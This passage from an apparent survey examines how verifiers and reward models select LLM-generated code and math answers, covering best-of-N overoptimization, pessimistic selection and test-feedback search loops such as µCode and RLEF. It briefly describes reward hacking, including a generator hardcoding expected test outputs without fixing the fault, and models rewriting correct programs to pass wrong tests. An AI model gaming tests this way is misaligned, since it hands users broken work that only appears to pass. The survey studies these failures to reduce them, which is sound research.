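Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported an early case of this problem in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained verifiers to recognise solutions with the right final answer, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that they introduced in the paper. With a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy improved up to 400 candidate solutions per problem and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to longer searches eventually finding wrong solutions to which the verifier gives high scores. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, which suggested to them that verifiers often rely on fairly crude signs of correctness.

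Gao and colleagues measured the effect, which they call overoptimization, in detail. Human judgments on the necessary scale would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human judges. They trained smaller proxy models to predict its preferences, used the proxies to choose among answers to general instructions, and scored the choices with the large model. The true score followed

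R = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n).

Here n is the number of candidates, and d measures how far selection moves the output from what the generator normally writes. The constant α reflects the initial benefit of selection, and β reflects the growing harm from the proxy's errors. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher scores and less overoptimization.

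Because d grows slowly with n, the formula implies that the true score declines gradually past its peak. If the peak is at n = 100, where d is 1.9, then at n = 1,000 d is only 2.4 and 92% of the improvement at the peak remains.

Other combinations of reward model and task lose much more accuracy. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model called OASST to choose among up to 512 answers. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

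In one example, the reward model ranked a long, step-by-step answer first out of 1,000, although it was wrong. The problem says that Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah, who does 400 pounds, but the answer calculates half of David's 100 pounds instead. It therefore gives the difference between Raymond and David as 50 pounds, when the correct difference is 100.

### Measurements on code

On code, the decline can start with the second candidate. Gui and colleagues examined 13 publicly released reward models on five tasks, using a 2024 collection with 32 answers per prompt. For each of the 65 pairs of model and task, they compared the share of correct answers among the four highest-scored with the share among all 32. The top four had a lower share of correct answers in six pairs, all on MBPP+, the only programming task.

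The success rate with the reward model Eurus-RM-7B peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at N = 32. With three other reward models, success was highest with a single random program and no selection. By N = 32, it had fallen by 16.5 points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 even with the much larger Nemotron-340B.

The other seven reward models had no such fault on MBPP+, and both SWE-RM and Zhu and colleagues' reward model improved selection, so learned verifiers can be useful for code. But SWE-RM could do worse with more candidates when its training set was small, and the performance of Jain and colleagues' system also dips at larger numbers of candidates.

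Gui and colleagues did not establish why the top of the ranking fails on code. Zhu and colleagues, who studied a different reward model, found that its wrong first choices were unusually long and full of technical vocabulary, which suggests one possible cause. The format of the input can also matter. In an experiment on MATH-500, Gui and colleagues gave the reward model Tulu-3 8B the same answers in several formats. When it received the question and the answer, the success rate peaked at N = 64, with no clear decline afterwards. When it received only the answer, the rate peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower by N = 256. Hiding the question but keeping the usual chat format caused no clear decline, so the missing question alone can't explain the drop.

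### Combining verifiers does not guarantee a good top score

One response is to average many verifiers, so that the choice doesn't depend on a single one. *Weaver*, the system from *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), combines the scores of reward models with the verdicts of language models acting as judges. Iyengar used its combined score to choose among answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, the top-scored answer was correct 86% of the time with four candidates and up to 93% with more. Picking at random among the answers the judges accepted reached only about 81%.

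On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same combined score reached only about 43%. Asking one randomly chosen judge about each answer and picking at random among the accepted answers did better, at 46% to 49%. Combining verifiers reduces the errors they make independently, but if most of them overrate the same wrong answer, its combined score will also be too high. A good result on one benchmark therefore isn't enough reason to use the same selector on another.

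### What best-of-N can guarantee

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove limits on how far best-of-N can fall short of an ideal selector. The limits depend on the reward model's error and on how often the generator writes good answers. They define the error as the average squared difference between the reward model's score r̂ and the true reward r*, over answers y that the generator writes for task x:

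ε² = E[(r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y))²].

Their measure of the generator, the coverage coefficient C, compares it with an ideal source of answers:

C = E[ideal(y) / generator(y)],

where ideal(y) and generator(y) are the probabilities that each produces the answer y, and the average is over the ideal source's answers. C is different from coverage as defined earlier, though the two are related. Suppose a correct program earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the ideal source writes only correct programs, in the same proportions as the generator. It then writes each of them 1/p times as often as the generator does, so C = 1/p. A generator that is right 10% of the time has a C of 10.

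In this right-or-wrong case, the shortfall of best-of-N is at most a constant times

e^(−N/C) + √(N ε²).

The first term is roughly the chance that the pool contains no correct program, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term is the loss caused by the reward model's errors, and it grows with N. Best-of-N can return a program only if one of the N draws produces it, so it returns that program at most N times as often as a single draw does. A rare program with a large scoring error can therefore be up to N times as common among the selected programs as among ordinary samples. The average squared error among the selected programs can be as high as Nε², and taking the square root gives the second term.

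With C = 10, ε = 0.05 and the constant left out, the bound is 0.53 at N = 10, 0.32 at N = 30 and 0.50 at N = 100. At N = 400 it reaches 1, which guarantees nothing. These are worst-case limits, so a particular reward model may do much better.

Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-N loses about √(N ε²), apart from logarithmic factors. These cases show that it can actually get worse as N grows, which an upper limit alone doesn't prove. The reward model's errors in these cases fall on answers that the generator rarely writes, so a small pool seldom contains one but a large pool usually does. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also derives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect score must eventually make results worse.

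When rewards have more than two levels and the ideal source strongly favours a few rare answers, best-of-N can lose an amount proportional to ε^(2/3) even with the best N, while a better algorithm's loss is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.01, these are 0.046 and 0.01 before constants. Best-of-N loses more because N has to be large enough to find good answers but small enough to avoid the reward model's worst errors.

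### Giving high scores less influence

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs. N controls how many answers it draws, and a second setting, β, controls how strongly it favours high scores. Each answer gets a weight

w = max(0, (r̂ − λ) / β),

where the algorithm chooses λ so that the weights in the pool average 1. It then goes through candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, returning the first one accepted. If it accepts none of the N candidates, it returns one more sample without checking it.

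Suppose five candidates score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 0.1, λ is 0.5 and the weights are 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The algorithm aims to return answers in proportion to their weights, so the first candidate has an 80% chance of being returned and the second a 20% chance. With β = 0.3, λ is 0.2 and the chances are 47%, 27%, 20%, 7% and 0%. With β = 0.05, only the first candidate has a positive weight, so the result is the same as best-of-5.

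For a fixed β, no answer's weight can be much more than the maximum possible reward divided by β. A rare, overrated program can therefore become only so many times more likely than it was under the generator, however large N is. Under best-of-N, that limit is N itself. Once N is large enough, the algorithm's shortfall stays below a constant times

√(C ε²) + βC + ε²/β.

N doesn't appear in the bound. The second term is the loss from being too cautious, and the third is the loss from trusting the scores too much. Setting β to √(ε²/C) makes all three terms equal, and the resulting guarantee is, up to a constant, the best any algorithm can give from the same information. The success rate may still fall somewhat as N grows, but not below the guaranteed level.

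Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic algorithm on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, among other tasks. With the weak reward model OASST, choosing the highest-scored of 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini (best-of-N) was 5.6% less accurate than taking a single sample, while the pessimistic method was 0.9% more accurate. With ArmoRM, a larger and better reward model, best-of-N improved accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. So pessimism mainly helps when the reward model is bad and N is too large.

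The theory predicts the same for answers that are either right or wrong, where best-of-N is already near-optimal if N is well chosen. Programs judged by whether they pass every test are answers of this kind, so we should not expect pessimism to raise the best achievable success rate by much.

Yu and colleagues consider this method too conservative because it limits all unusual answers, including good ones. Their alternative lowers scores only for answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. They train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal state. Its predictions should be accurate for familiar answers and poor for unfamiliar ones, so they subtract a multiple of its squared prediction error from each answer's score before choosing one.

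On GSM8K, this raised accuracy at N = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%, and the long laundry answer dropped from first place to 996th. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model was misleading enough that accuracy still fell to 11.0% with the more cautious combined score, while ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer kept accuracy at 22.1%.

### What the remedies need and what they can't detect

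Each remedy has a setting that someone must choose. The best β depends on C and ε, which vary between tasks and which users normally don't know. Huang and colleagues reported results for the best β they tried. Yu and colleagues' method requires choosing how strongly to penalise unfamiliarity. It also needs answers to train the network, but they don't have to be labelled.

The simplest remedy is to limit N, but choosing the limit requires labelled programs. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to check whether the top-scored answers were worse than average and, if so, to choose a smaller N. On the other half, this raised success by 9.2 percentage points across the six faulty MBPP+ combinations, compared with always using 32 candidates. The ordinary accuracy of the ranking was almost as good as their measure of the top scores at predicting where a limit would help, so it is a useful warning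 sign even though it doesn't determine the success rate at large N. The spread of the highest scores was worse than chance at predicting where a limit would help, because unlabelled scores don't show whether the top programs are right.

Even with ideal settings, these methods can only choose among programs the verifier has already scored. Huang and colleagues prove that any algorithm limited to the generator's samples, their probabilities and the reward model's scores must sometimes fall short by at least ¼√(C ε²), however many samples it draws. With C = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is a shortfall of at least 0.11.

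Suppose that, in the sorting task, the verifier scores the program that drops repeated words above the correct one. A smaller N makes it less likely that both are in the pool, and pessimism gives the correct program some chance of being picked. Penalising unfamiliar code won't help, because the wrong program is short, tidy and conventional. None of these methods detects that the wrong program returns "one two" for the input "two one two". The error can be worked out from the program's text, but the verifier's score doesn't reflect it, and adjusting that score involves no further check of the program.

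Running the program on that input reveals the error. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) applies a similar check to mathematics answers. A small language model writes code to check the calculations, the system discards answers that fail, and a reward model ranks the rest. With this check, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model choosing among many answers did better on MATH than an 8-billion-parameter one. The check can still be wrong, since the small model writes the code and interprets its result, but it adds information that wasn't in the original score.

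Even a partial check of a program can be worthwhile. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) compares full test suites with quicker methods, such as compiling each program or running only some of its tests. Filtering candidates with these quicker methods before a reward model ranks them was 11.64 times as fast as running the full suites, but 8.26% less accurate.

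## Searching in turns until the tests pass

µCode, the system that Jain and colleagues built, runs the verifier's top-scored program on the public tests and, if it fails, shows the generator the error message before the next attempt.

### The loop

In Python, the search looks like this:

```python
def search(task, N=5, T=3):
    history = [task]
    for turn in range(1, T + 1):
        candidates = [generator(history) for _ in range(N)]
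        best = max(candidates, key=lambda program: verifier(task, program))
        passed, errors = run(best, public_tests)
        if passed or turn == T:
            return best
        history = history + [best, errors]
```

The history starts with only the task. In each turn, the generator writes N complete programs from the same history. The verifier scores each one, and `max` keeps the program with the highest score. The next line runs that program on the public tests and records whether it passed them all, along with any error messages. If it passed, or if this was the last turn, the search returns it. Otherwise, the loop adds the program and its errors to the history and starts another turn.

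The loop adds only the selected program to the history and discards the other N − 1. This limits the search to N × T generator calls, or 15 with N = 5 and T = 3. If the search instead continued from every failed candidate, five programs in the first turn could lead to 25 in the second and 125 in the third, for a total of 155.

The verifier doesn't see the history, so it can't tell which programs have already failed.

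### A search that takes three turns

Suppose the task is to return True if a string reads the same backwards. In the two public tests, "abca" should give False and "bob" should give True. The table shows a search with two candidates per turn. The three programs the search runs come from Jain and colleagues' illustration of a multi-turn search, but the other candidates and all the scores are invented.

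| Turn | What the candidate does | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares the first letter with the last | 1.8 | Fails: returns True for "abca" |
| 1 | Compares the string with its reverse | 1.5 | Not run |
| 2 | Compares the first letter with the reversed string | 1.2 | Fails: returns False for "bob" |
| 2 | Always returns False | 0.3 | Not run |
| 3 | Compares the string with its reverse | 1.5 | Passes both tests |
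| 3 | Compares the first letter with the reversed string | 1.2 | Not run |

In the first turn, the verifier scores a wrong program above a correct one. The wrong program fails the test on "abca", so the search continues. But the loop discards the correct program without running it, and the generator has to write it again two turns later.

The error message is of limited help to the generator. In µCode's sample for HumanEval, it is Python's ordinary error report, which shows the failed test but not the value the program returned. After the first turn above, the report would show that "abca" should give False, and the generator would have to work out why its program returned something else.

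The search would have gone worse if the generator had written the first program again in the second turn. That program's score would still be 1.8, so the verifier would have picked it again and wasted a turn on a known failure. This can easily happen with an untrained generator. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that Llama models often repeated the same program even after feedback on its errors. A simple fix would be to skip any program that has already failed.

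### Why a high score cannot end the search

Jain and colleagues argue that the loop reduces the harm from verifier errors because the search continues until a program passes the public tests, even if the verifier gives a failing program a high score. In the example, the scoring error added one turn to the loop, whereas ordinary best-of-2 would have returned the program that compares only the first and last letters.

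This protection ends at the last turn, when the loop returns the selected program even if it has just failed a test. An application could warn the user in that case, since it has the test result. The argument also assumes that the generator can recover from a failed attempt, and Jain and colleagues make the same assumption in their theoretical analysis. Finally, a wrong program that passes the public tests still ends the search.

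The stopping rule doesn't need a learned verifier. Gehring and colleagues used the same rule in RLEF (reinforcement learning with execution feedback), where the generator writes one program per turn, so there is nothing to rank. The loop runs each program on the public tests and stops if the program passes or the loop reaches the turn limit, normally three. Otherwise, the generator gets the test results and writes another program.

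Gehring and colleagues trained the generator to make better use of these results. At the end of each search, the generator received a reward of 1 if the final program passed all the public and private tests, and −1 if it failed any. It also received a penalty of 0.2 for each answer without valid code.

They kept the private tests out of the loop because running a full test suite every turn can be slow, and because a generator whose feedback includes the expected outputs could copy them into its next program. In the example above, it could add a line that returns False for "abca" without fixing the real fault.

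µCode thus adds a learned verifier to a loop that can work without one. The tests decide when to stop, and the verifier decides which program to test.

### Running one candidate or all of them

The published algorithm runs only the top-scored program in each turn, but Jain and colleagues obtained their main results by running all N candidates on the public tests and using the verifier to choose among those that passed. If none passed, the verifier chose which failed program to add to the history.

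Both procedures make at most 15 generator calls with N = 5 and T = 3. The published algorithm runs at most three programs, while the run-all procedure may run all 15. But the run-all procedure makes fewer generator calls on average, because it can stop as soon as any candidate passes.

Suppose each candidate has a 30% chance of passing the public tests, the verifier's favourite has a 45% chance, and these chances stay the same in every turn. The published algorithm then takes an average of

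1 + 0.55 + 0.55² = 1.85 turns,

which means 9.3 generator calls and 1.85 program runs. If the candidates are independent, all five fail with probability 0.7^5 = 0.17, so the run-all procedure takes

1 + 0.17 + 0.17² = 1.20 turns,

or 6.0 generator calls and 6.0 program runs. It runs about three times as many programs but makes a third fewer generator calls.

For short exercises, this is usually worthwhile, because a test runs in a fraction of a second and writing a program with a language model takes longer. It is harder to justify when programs are slow to run. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* that a run of MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, can take up to nine hours. Running five candidates per turn would then take a lot of computing time.

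A search can get the run-all result with fewer runs by running the candidates in order of score and stopping at the first one that passes. That program is the highest-scored passing candidate, so the run-all procedure would have chosen it too. In the first turn of the example, the top-scored program would fail, and the search would then run the correct one and stop. The search needs all N runs only when the first N − 1 candidates fail.

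### How much the verifier and the tests each contribute

Jain and colleagues tested µCode using models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (1B and 8B) on HumanEval and the 500 test exercises of MBPP. Each search had up to three turns, with five candidates per turn. Each task had one public test, and the rest were private. The public test was one of the official tests for MBPP and an example from the task description for HumanEval.

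The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with four ways of choosing a program in each turn: picking one at random, taking the one the verifier scores highest, taking any that passes the public test, and using the verifier to choose among those that pass. "Base" is the original Llama model, and "µCode" is the generator after training.

| Generator and benchmark | Random | Verifier | Public test | Public test and verifier |
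|---|---|---|---|---|
| µCode 1B, MBPP | 37.9 | 45.1 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| µCode 1B, HumanEval | 31.5 | 35.4 | 39.0 | 41.7 |
| µCode 8B, MBPP | 60.5 | 64.3 | 68.7 | 68.8 |
| µCode 8B, HumanEval | 59.1 | 60.4 | 59.1 | 62.2 |
| Base 1B, MBPP | 34.4 | 40.3 | 48.6 | 48.5 |
| Base 1B, HumanEval | 23.0 | 27.0 | 31.9 | 34.3 |
| Base 8B, MBPP | 59.3 | 61.1 | 67.2 | 68.1 |
| Base 8B, HumanEval | 57.9 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.2 |

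The rules differ only in how they pick a program within the search, so the verifier column should match the published algorithm. The last column shows the run-all procedure.

With the 1B µCode generator, a single public test was more useful than the learned verifier. Adding the test to the verifier raised success by 5.6 points on MBPP and 6.3 on HumanEval, while adding the verifier to the test raised it by only 0.9 and 2.7.

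With the larger 8B generator, however, choosing by the public test was no better on HumanEval than choosing at random. Each method solved 59.1% of tasks, while the test and verifier together solved 62.2%. One likely reason is that most of the 8B model's programs already passed the public test, including many of the wrong ones. The test would then remove few candidates, leaving most of the selection to the verifier.

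Combining the public test with the verifier did not always help. With the base 1B model on MBPP, the combination solved 48.5% of tasks, against 48.6% for the public test alone. With the base 8B model on HumanEval, it matched the verifier alone, at 61.2%. Many of these differences are also small. One HumanEval task is worth 0.6 points, so the 8B µCode generator's gain from 59.1% to 62.2% is about five tasks.

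Jain and colleagues also ran the search with the 1B µCode generator writing one program per turn, always taking the most probable next token instead of sampling at random. This solved 37.9% of MBPP tasks and 35.4% of HumanEval tasks. The full search therefore added 12.8 points on MBPP and 6.3 on HumanEval.

On HumanEval, however, choosing among five candidates by the verifier's score alone reached 35.4%, the same as writing one program per turn. Random sampling makes the average candidate worse (a random choice reached 31.5%), and the verifier only made up for that loss, so the improvement came from running the candidates.

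### The verifier's two jobs

In the run-all procedure, the verifier matters when several candidates pass the public tests, because it can favour one that will also pass the private tests. It also matters when all of them fail, because it chooses which failed program the generator will learn from.

In the sorting task, for example, both programs pass the test "three one five", but the verifier might still rank the correct one higher.

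A system can also make that choice without a verifier. *S* (2025) describes one that asks a language model for an input on which two candidates may behave differently, runs both programs on it, and shows the model the outputs before the model chooses. For the two sorting programs, "two one two" would be such an input. This takes extra model calls and program runs, but it provides new evidence about how the programs behave.

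The choice of which failed program to use for feedback matters because some error messages are more useful than others. The error from a nearly correct program may help locate the remaining fault, while the error from a nonsensical program may help little. In an example from Jain and colleagues, none of the first turn's three highest-scored programs is correct. After feedback on the top one, two of the next three closely resemble earlier attempts. The verifier picks a new program that extracts a single digit and multiplies it, which is closer to the solution. In the third turn, the generator writes two correct programs, and the verifier picks one of them.

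But the verifier's training doesn't directly teach it to choose failed programs whose errors are useful. Every failed program has the same label, 0, and the Bradley-Terry loss never compares two failed programs. Any ability to rank them comes from learning to separate right programs from wrong ones, so the verifier may prefer a program that looks nearly correct over one whose error would help more.

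*MURPHY* (2025) shows how to measure the value of a failed program more directly, although it uses the measure to train a generator. In one version, a failed program receives the highest reward earned by itself or any of its later revisions. If a program passes 40% of the tests and its two revisions pass 20% and 100%, its reward rises from 0.4 to 1.0. A verifier trained on such rewards could learn which failures lead to repairs.

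µCode's results don't show how much each job contributes. Moving from the public test alone to the test and verifier together changes both the choice among passing programs and the choice among failures. An experiment could separate them by using the verifier in only one of the two situations and choosing at random in the other.

### More candidates per turn

Jain and colleagues also varied the number of candidates per turn from 1 to 11, using the 1B µCode generator. Success improved little beyond five candidates on MBPP and fell beyond seven on HumanEval.

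They don't explain the fall. One possible cause, as in ordinary best-of-N, is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a program the reward model badly overrates. The public test removes such a program only if the program fails it.

Stopping early could also contribute if the search runs every candidate. Suppose a task is so difficult that no first-turn candidate is correct, but each has a 5% chance of passing the public test. The search would then end on a wrong program in the first turn 23% of the time with five candidates and 43% of the time with 11, leaving no later turns in which to improve the program.

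The fall may also be partly noise, because a change of a few points on HumanEval involves only a handful of tasks. Still, the result shows that adding a test to the loop doesn't guarantee that more candidates will help.

### Turns compared with independent samples

A search with three turns of five candidates can generate up to 15 programs. An alternative is to sample 15 programs independently in a single turn and run the same public tests on them. Jain and colleagues show that µCode's success rate rises with each turn, but so does the number of programs it has generated. They don't compare the search with a single turn of 15 candidates, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain comes from feedback.

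Gehring and colleagues made this kind of comparison for searches with one program per turn. They gave each generator a budget of three programs, written either independently or in up to three turns with feedback. The table shows the percentage of the 165 problems in the CodeContests test set that each generator solved.

| Generator | Three independent programs | Up to three turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 |
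| Llama 3.1 8B after RLEF | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B after RLEF | 30.3 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 25.3 | 24.3 |

Without special training, feedback made little difference, and two of the three models did slightly better when they sampled programs independently. After RLEF, taking turns raised the 70B model's success by 9.8 points. The loop was the same in both cases, so its value depended mainly on whether the generator had learned to use the feedback.

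The advantage was smaller on easier tasks. For the trained 70B model, it was 1.8 points on HumanEval+ and 4.6 on MBPP+. The benchmarks used for µCode are much closer to these two than to CodeContests.

Another experiment separated the effect of the feedback's content from the effect of the extra attempts. Gehring and colleagues replaced the feedback with test results from a faulty program for an unrelated problem, but still ended the search when a program passed the public tests. The success rate of a single search fell, and the drop grew with the turn limit. But the chance that at least one of ten searches would succeed fell only slightly.

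Even if the feedback were irrelevant, the generator could still write a series of different programs, and the search could stop when one passed the public tests. Part of the benefit of taking turns therefore comes from having more attempts. Accurate feedback makes a given search more likely to repair its program.

Gehring and colleagues divided a fixed number of programs among searches with different turn limits. The trained models did best with a limit of five turns per search. Raising the limit to ten brought no further benefit, so the extra programs were better used to start new searches.

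### Later tests and larger models

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their models had at most eight billion parameters, their training set was small and all the programs were in Python. The test tasks were also short. A single function is quick to run and easy for the generator to rewrite in full each turn, but a change to a large software project is harder to handle this way.

Passing the public test is also weaker evidence that a program is correct because the prompt includes that test, so the generator can write code to fit it. The paper describes one public test per task, but its sample prompts list two for a HumanEval task and three for an MBPP task.

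Running the tests is still useful when the prompt includes them. Maimon and colleagues found that a single program from Qwen3-32B passed the public tests on only 56.3% of 282 CodeContests problems, although the problem descriptions contained those tests. For 79.0% of the problems, at least one of ten programs passed, and running the tests can identify it.

They also tried a longer loop with CWM, Meta's 32-billion-parameter code model. The model could write up to ten programs. After each one, it received test results and decided whether to submit the program or revise it. With real test results, the trained model solved 65.3% of the CodeContests problems, compared with 60.8% for a version trained to write one program without feedback.

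That experiment mainly tested replacing the test run with a prediction. The model worked through its own program step by step and predicted the output for each public test. After training for this task, it solved 63.2% of the problems, only 2.1 points fewer than with real results. But models without that training did worse in the loop than with a single attempt, by 10.6 points for Qwen3-32B and 4.8 for the original CWM, because they often predicted the wrong output and ignored the feedback. A predicted test result can be wrong in the same way as a verifier's score, so it protects less against errors than running the program does.

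Even with training, one search of up to ten turns solved fewer problems than choosing the best of ten independent programs. Maimon and colleagues suggest that the model keeps repairing its first approach instead of trying others. The search also averaged only 3.33 turns, so the two methods did not use the same amount of computation. Sampling several candidates per turn, as µCode does, might add some variety, but the candidates in each later turn still all start from the same failed program.

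In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) question whether the search should stop when the public tests pass. They let a model continue for up to eight turns. Once its program passes those tests, they prompt it to check the program again for cases that the hidden tests might cover. This gives the model a chance to correct a wrong program that µCode would already have returned.

Continuing can also make the model break a correct program. In Maimon and colleagues' loop, which used the model's own predictions of test results, revisions fixed a failing program in 10.4% of cases and broke a correct one in 5.0%, so overall success rose from 57.8% to 63.2%. Real test results might have prevented some of the harmful revisions. µCode's rule avoids this risk for any program that passes, because the search ends before the generator can change it.

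The rule offers no such protection when a public test is wrong. Chen and colleagues deliberately added wrong tests and found that both open and commercial models would change correct programs to pass them. In one example, a model's first program passed every correct test but failed two wrong ones. Given one of those failures, the model revised the program, which then passed that wrong test but failed most of the hidden tests. µCode's loop would also have rejected the first program and generated another.

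*MURPHY* compares its training method, which uses no learned verifier, with µCode's on three newer models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-2-7B. All the generators revised one program at a time and stopped when the visible tests passed. With up to three turns, the generators trained by *MURPHY*'s method did better than µCode's on HumanEval and MBPP with every model, and on LiveCodeBench with Qwen3-4B.

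That comparison is about how to train the generator, because a verifier has nothing to choose between when each turn produces only one program. The experiments with CWM and the 70B Llama model don't use a learned verifier in the loop either. They show that larger models can benefit from running their programs and trying again, but the evidence that a verifier helps choose a better program within each turn still comes from µCode's 1B and 8B models.

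## What the test check guarantees

A search that stops only when its selected program passes the public tests returns fewer wrong programs than best-of-N. We can calculate the reduction using q, the chance that the verifier's pick is correct, and f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept.

### Three ways a search can end

The search can end with a correct program that passes the tests, with a wrong program that passes them, or at turn T with nothing that passes. Suppose the tests accept every correct program, and q and f are the same in every turn, whatever happened before. Then in each turn:

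- a correct program passes with probability q
- a wrong program passes with probability f(1 − q)
- the pick fails with probability r = (1 − f)(1 − q), and the search goes on

The search reaches the second turn with probability r, the third with probability r², and so on. Adding up the turns gives

P(correct) = q(1 + r + … + r^(T−1)) = q / (q + f(1 − q)) × (1 − r^T)

P(wrong but passing) = f(1 − q) / (q + f(1 − q)) × (1 − r^T)

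P(nothing passes) = r^T.

The fraction in the first line is the precision of acceptance. The chance of returning a wrong program that passes is f(1 − q) times the sum 1 + r + … + r^(T−1). Each of the T terms in that sum is at most 1, so the chance is at most T × f × (1 − q).

The three-bin verifier from the earlier example overrates a few wrong programs, so its pick is correct with probability 0.555 when it chooses among 5 candidates but only 0.314 when it chooses among 50. The table shows the results of adding tests with f = 0.1.

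| Candidates per turn | Turn limit | Correct | Wrong but passing | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 5 | none | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 50 | none | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0 |

With a single turn, the tests replace most wrong results with no result, but they don't make a correct result any more likely. Later turns then produce correct programs in many of the cases that had no result.

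The test check reduces the damage from a bad pick but doesn't eliminate it. With three turns, the larger pool does much worse than the smaller one and returns twice as many wrong programs. The larger pool is hardly better than a search with no verifier, which writes one random program per turn (q = 0.30) and ends with a correct program 61% of the time.

Passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 1/f, which is 10 here. With 50 candidates, the odds rise from 0.46 to 4.6, a precision of 0.82. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* that each further check multiplies the odds again, provided its mistakes are independent of those of the earlier checks. A second test suite with f = 0.1 and independent mistakes would raise the precision to 0.98, but running the same suite twice would add nothing.

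The search described so far runs only the top-scored program in each turn. Running every candidate, as Jain and colleagues did in their main experiments, limits errors in the larger pool much better. With 50 candidates, three turns and the same tests, the search returns a correct program 87% of the time and a wrong one 13% of the time, because most of the overrated wrong programs fail the tests before the verifier can pick them. With 5 candidates, however, running all of them leaves the success rate at 87% and raises the share of wrong results from 7% to 12%, because more wrong programs can pass the tests and almost every search returns a program.

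### A ceiling that more turns can't raise

Iyengar derives the same formula for a different procedure, which draws N candidates at once and picks at random among those the tests accept. If p is the chance that one candidate is correct and τ is the share of correct programs that the tests accept, then

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p).

The proof assigns each candidate a random arrival time. Picking at random among the accepted candidates is then the same as taking the first accepted one to arrive, as a search that stops at the first pass does. Replacing p with q and N with T describes such a search.

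As N grows, success approaches a/s, the precision of acceptance. More attempts raise the chance that some program passes, but only a better pick or stricter tests can make a passing program more likely to be correct. Tests that reject some correct programs do much less harm than tests that accept incorrect ones. If the tests reject 5% of correct programs, success in the example with 5 candidates and 3 turns falls from 0.87 to 0.85.

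Iyengar also compares imperfect tests with perfect ones, which never accept a wrong program. In the notation used here, imperfect tests lower the success rate by at most T × f × (1 − q), the same expression as before. With 5 candidates and three turns, perfect tests would give a success rate of 0.91. The imperfect tests lower this by 0.05, and the limit is 0.13.

Zhao and colleagues and *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) both show that the search takes 1/s turns on average if there is no turn limit. That is 1.7 turns (about 8 programs) with 5 candidates per turn, and 2.6 turns (about 131 programs) with 50.

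The maximum share of accepted picks that are correct is lowest on hard tasks. If the pick is correct only 2% of the time and the tests accept 5% of wrong programs, that share is at most 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.049), or 29%. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) reports a similar effect when a fixed number of attempts is divided among many problems, using a related model's earlier runs to identify which problems are worth further attempts. With a reliable check, using this information raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. When the check accepted 5% of wrong attempts, the gain almost disappeared.

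### Later turns are less reliable

The calculation assumes that turns are independent, but a failed turn is evidence that the task is hard. Bae likewise notes that each failed attempt lowers the estimated chance that the next one will succeed.

Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with q = 0.95, and half are hard, with q = 0.16. The average is still 0.555. Stroebl and colleagues use a similar mixture of easy and hard tasks to model resampling. With f = 0.1, the turns look like this:

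| Turn | Chance that the search reaches it | Chance that the pick is correct | Precision of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the tasks that remain after the first turn are hard, so the second turn helps much less than the formula predicts. After three turns, the search has returned a correct program 68% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, whereas the formula predicts 87% and 7%.

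The limit T × f × (1 − q) still holds here, at 0.13, because it is just the sum of the chances of a wrong program passing in each turn. But it must be calculated with the average of f(1 − q) over tasks, which can be larger than the average of f times the average of 1 − q. Suppose the tests accept 2% of wrong programs on half the tasks, where q is 0.9, and 18% on the other half, where q is 0.2. The averages of f and 1 − q are 0.10 and 0.45, which multiply to 0.045. The average of f(1 − q) is higher, at 0.073, because the tests are weakest on the tasks where wrong programs are most common.

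Feedback also makes the turns depend on one another. A useful error message can raise q in the next turn, while a generator that repeats its failed program wastes a turn. The message can also raise f if the generator rewrites its program to fit the failed test without fixing the underlying fault. Another reason for caution is that, in Zhao and colleagues' measurements on chains of arithmetic steps, GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied too much between steps for a single rate to describe the data.

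### When the verifier and the tests make the same mistakes

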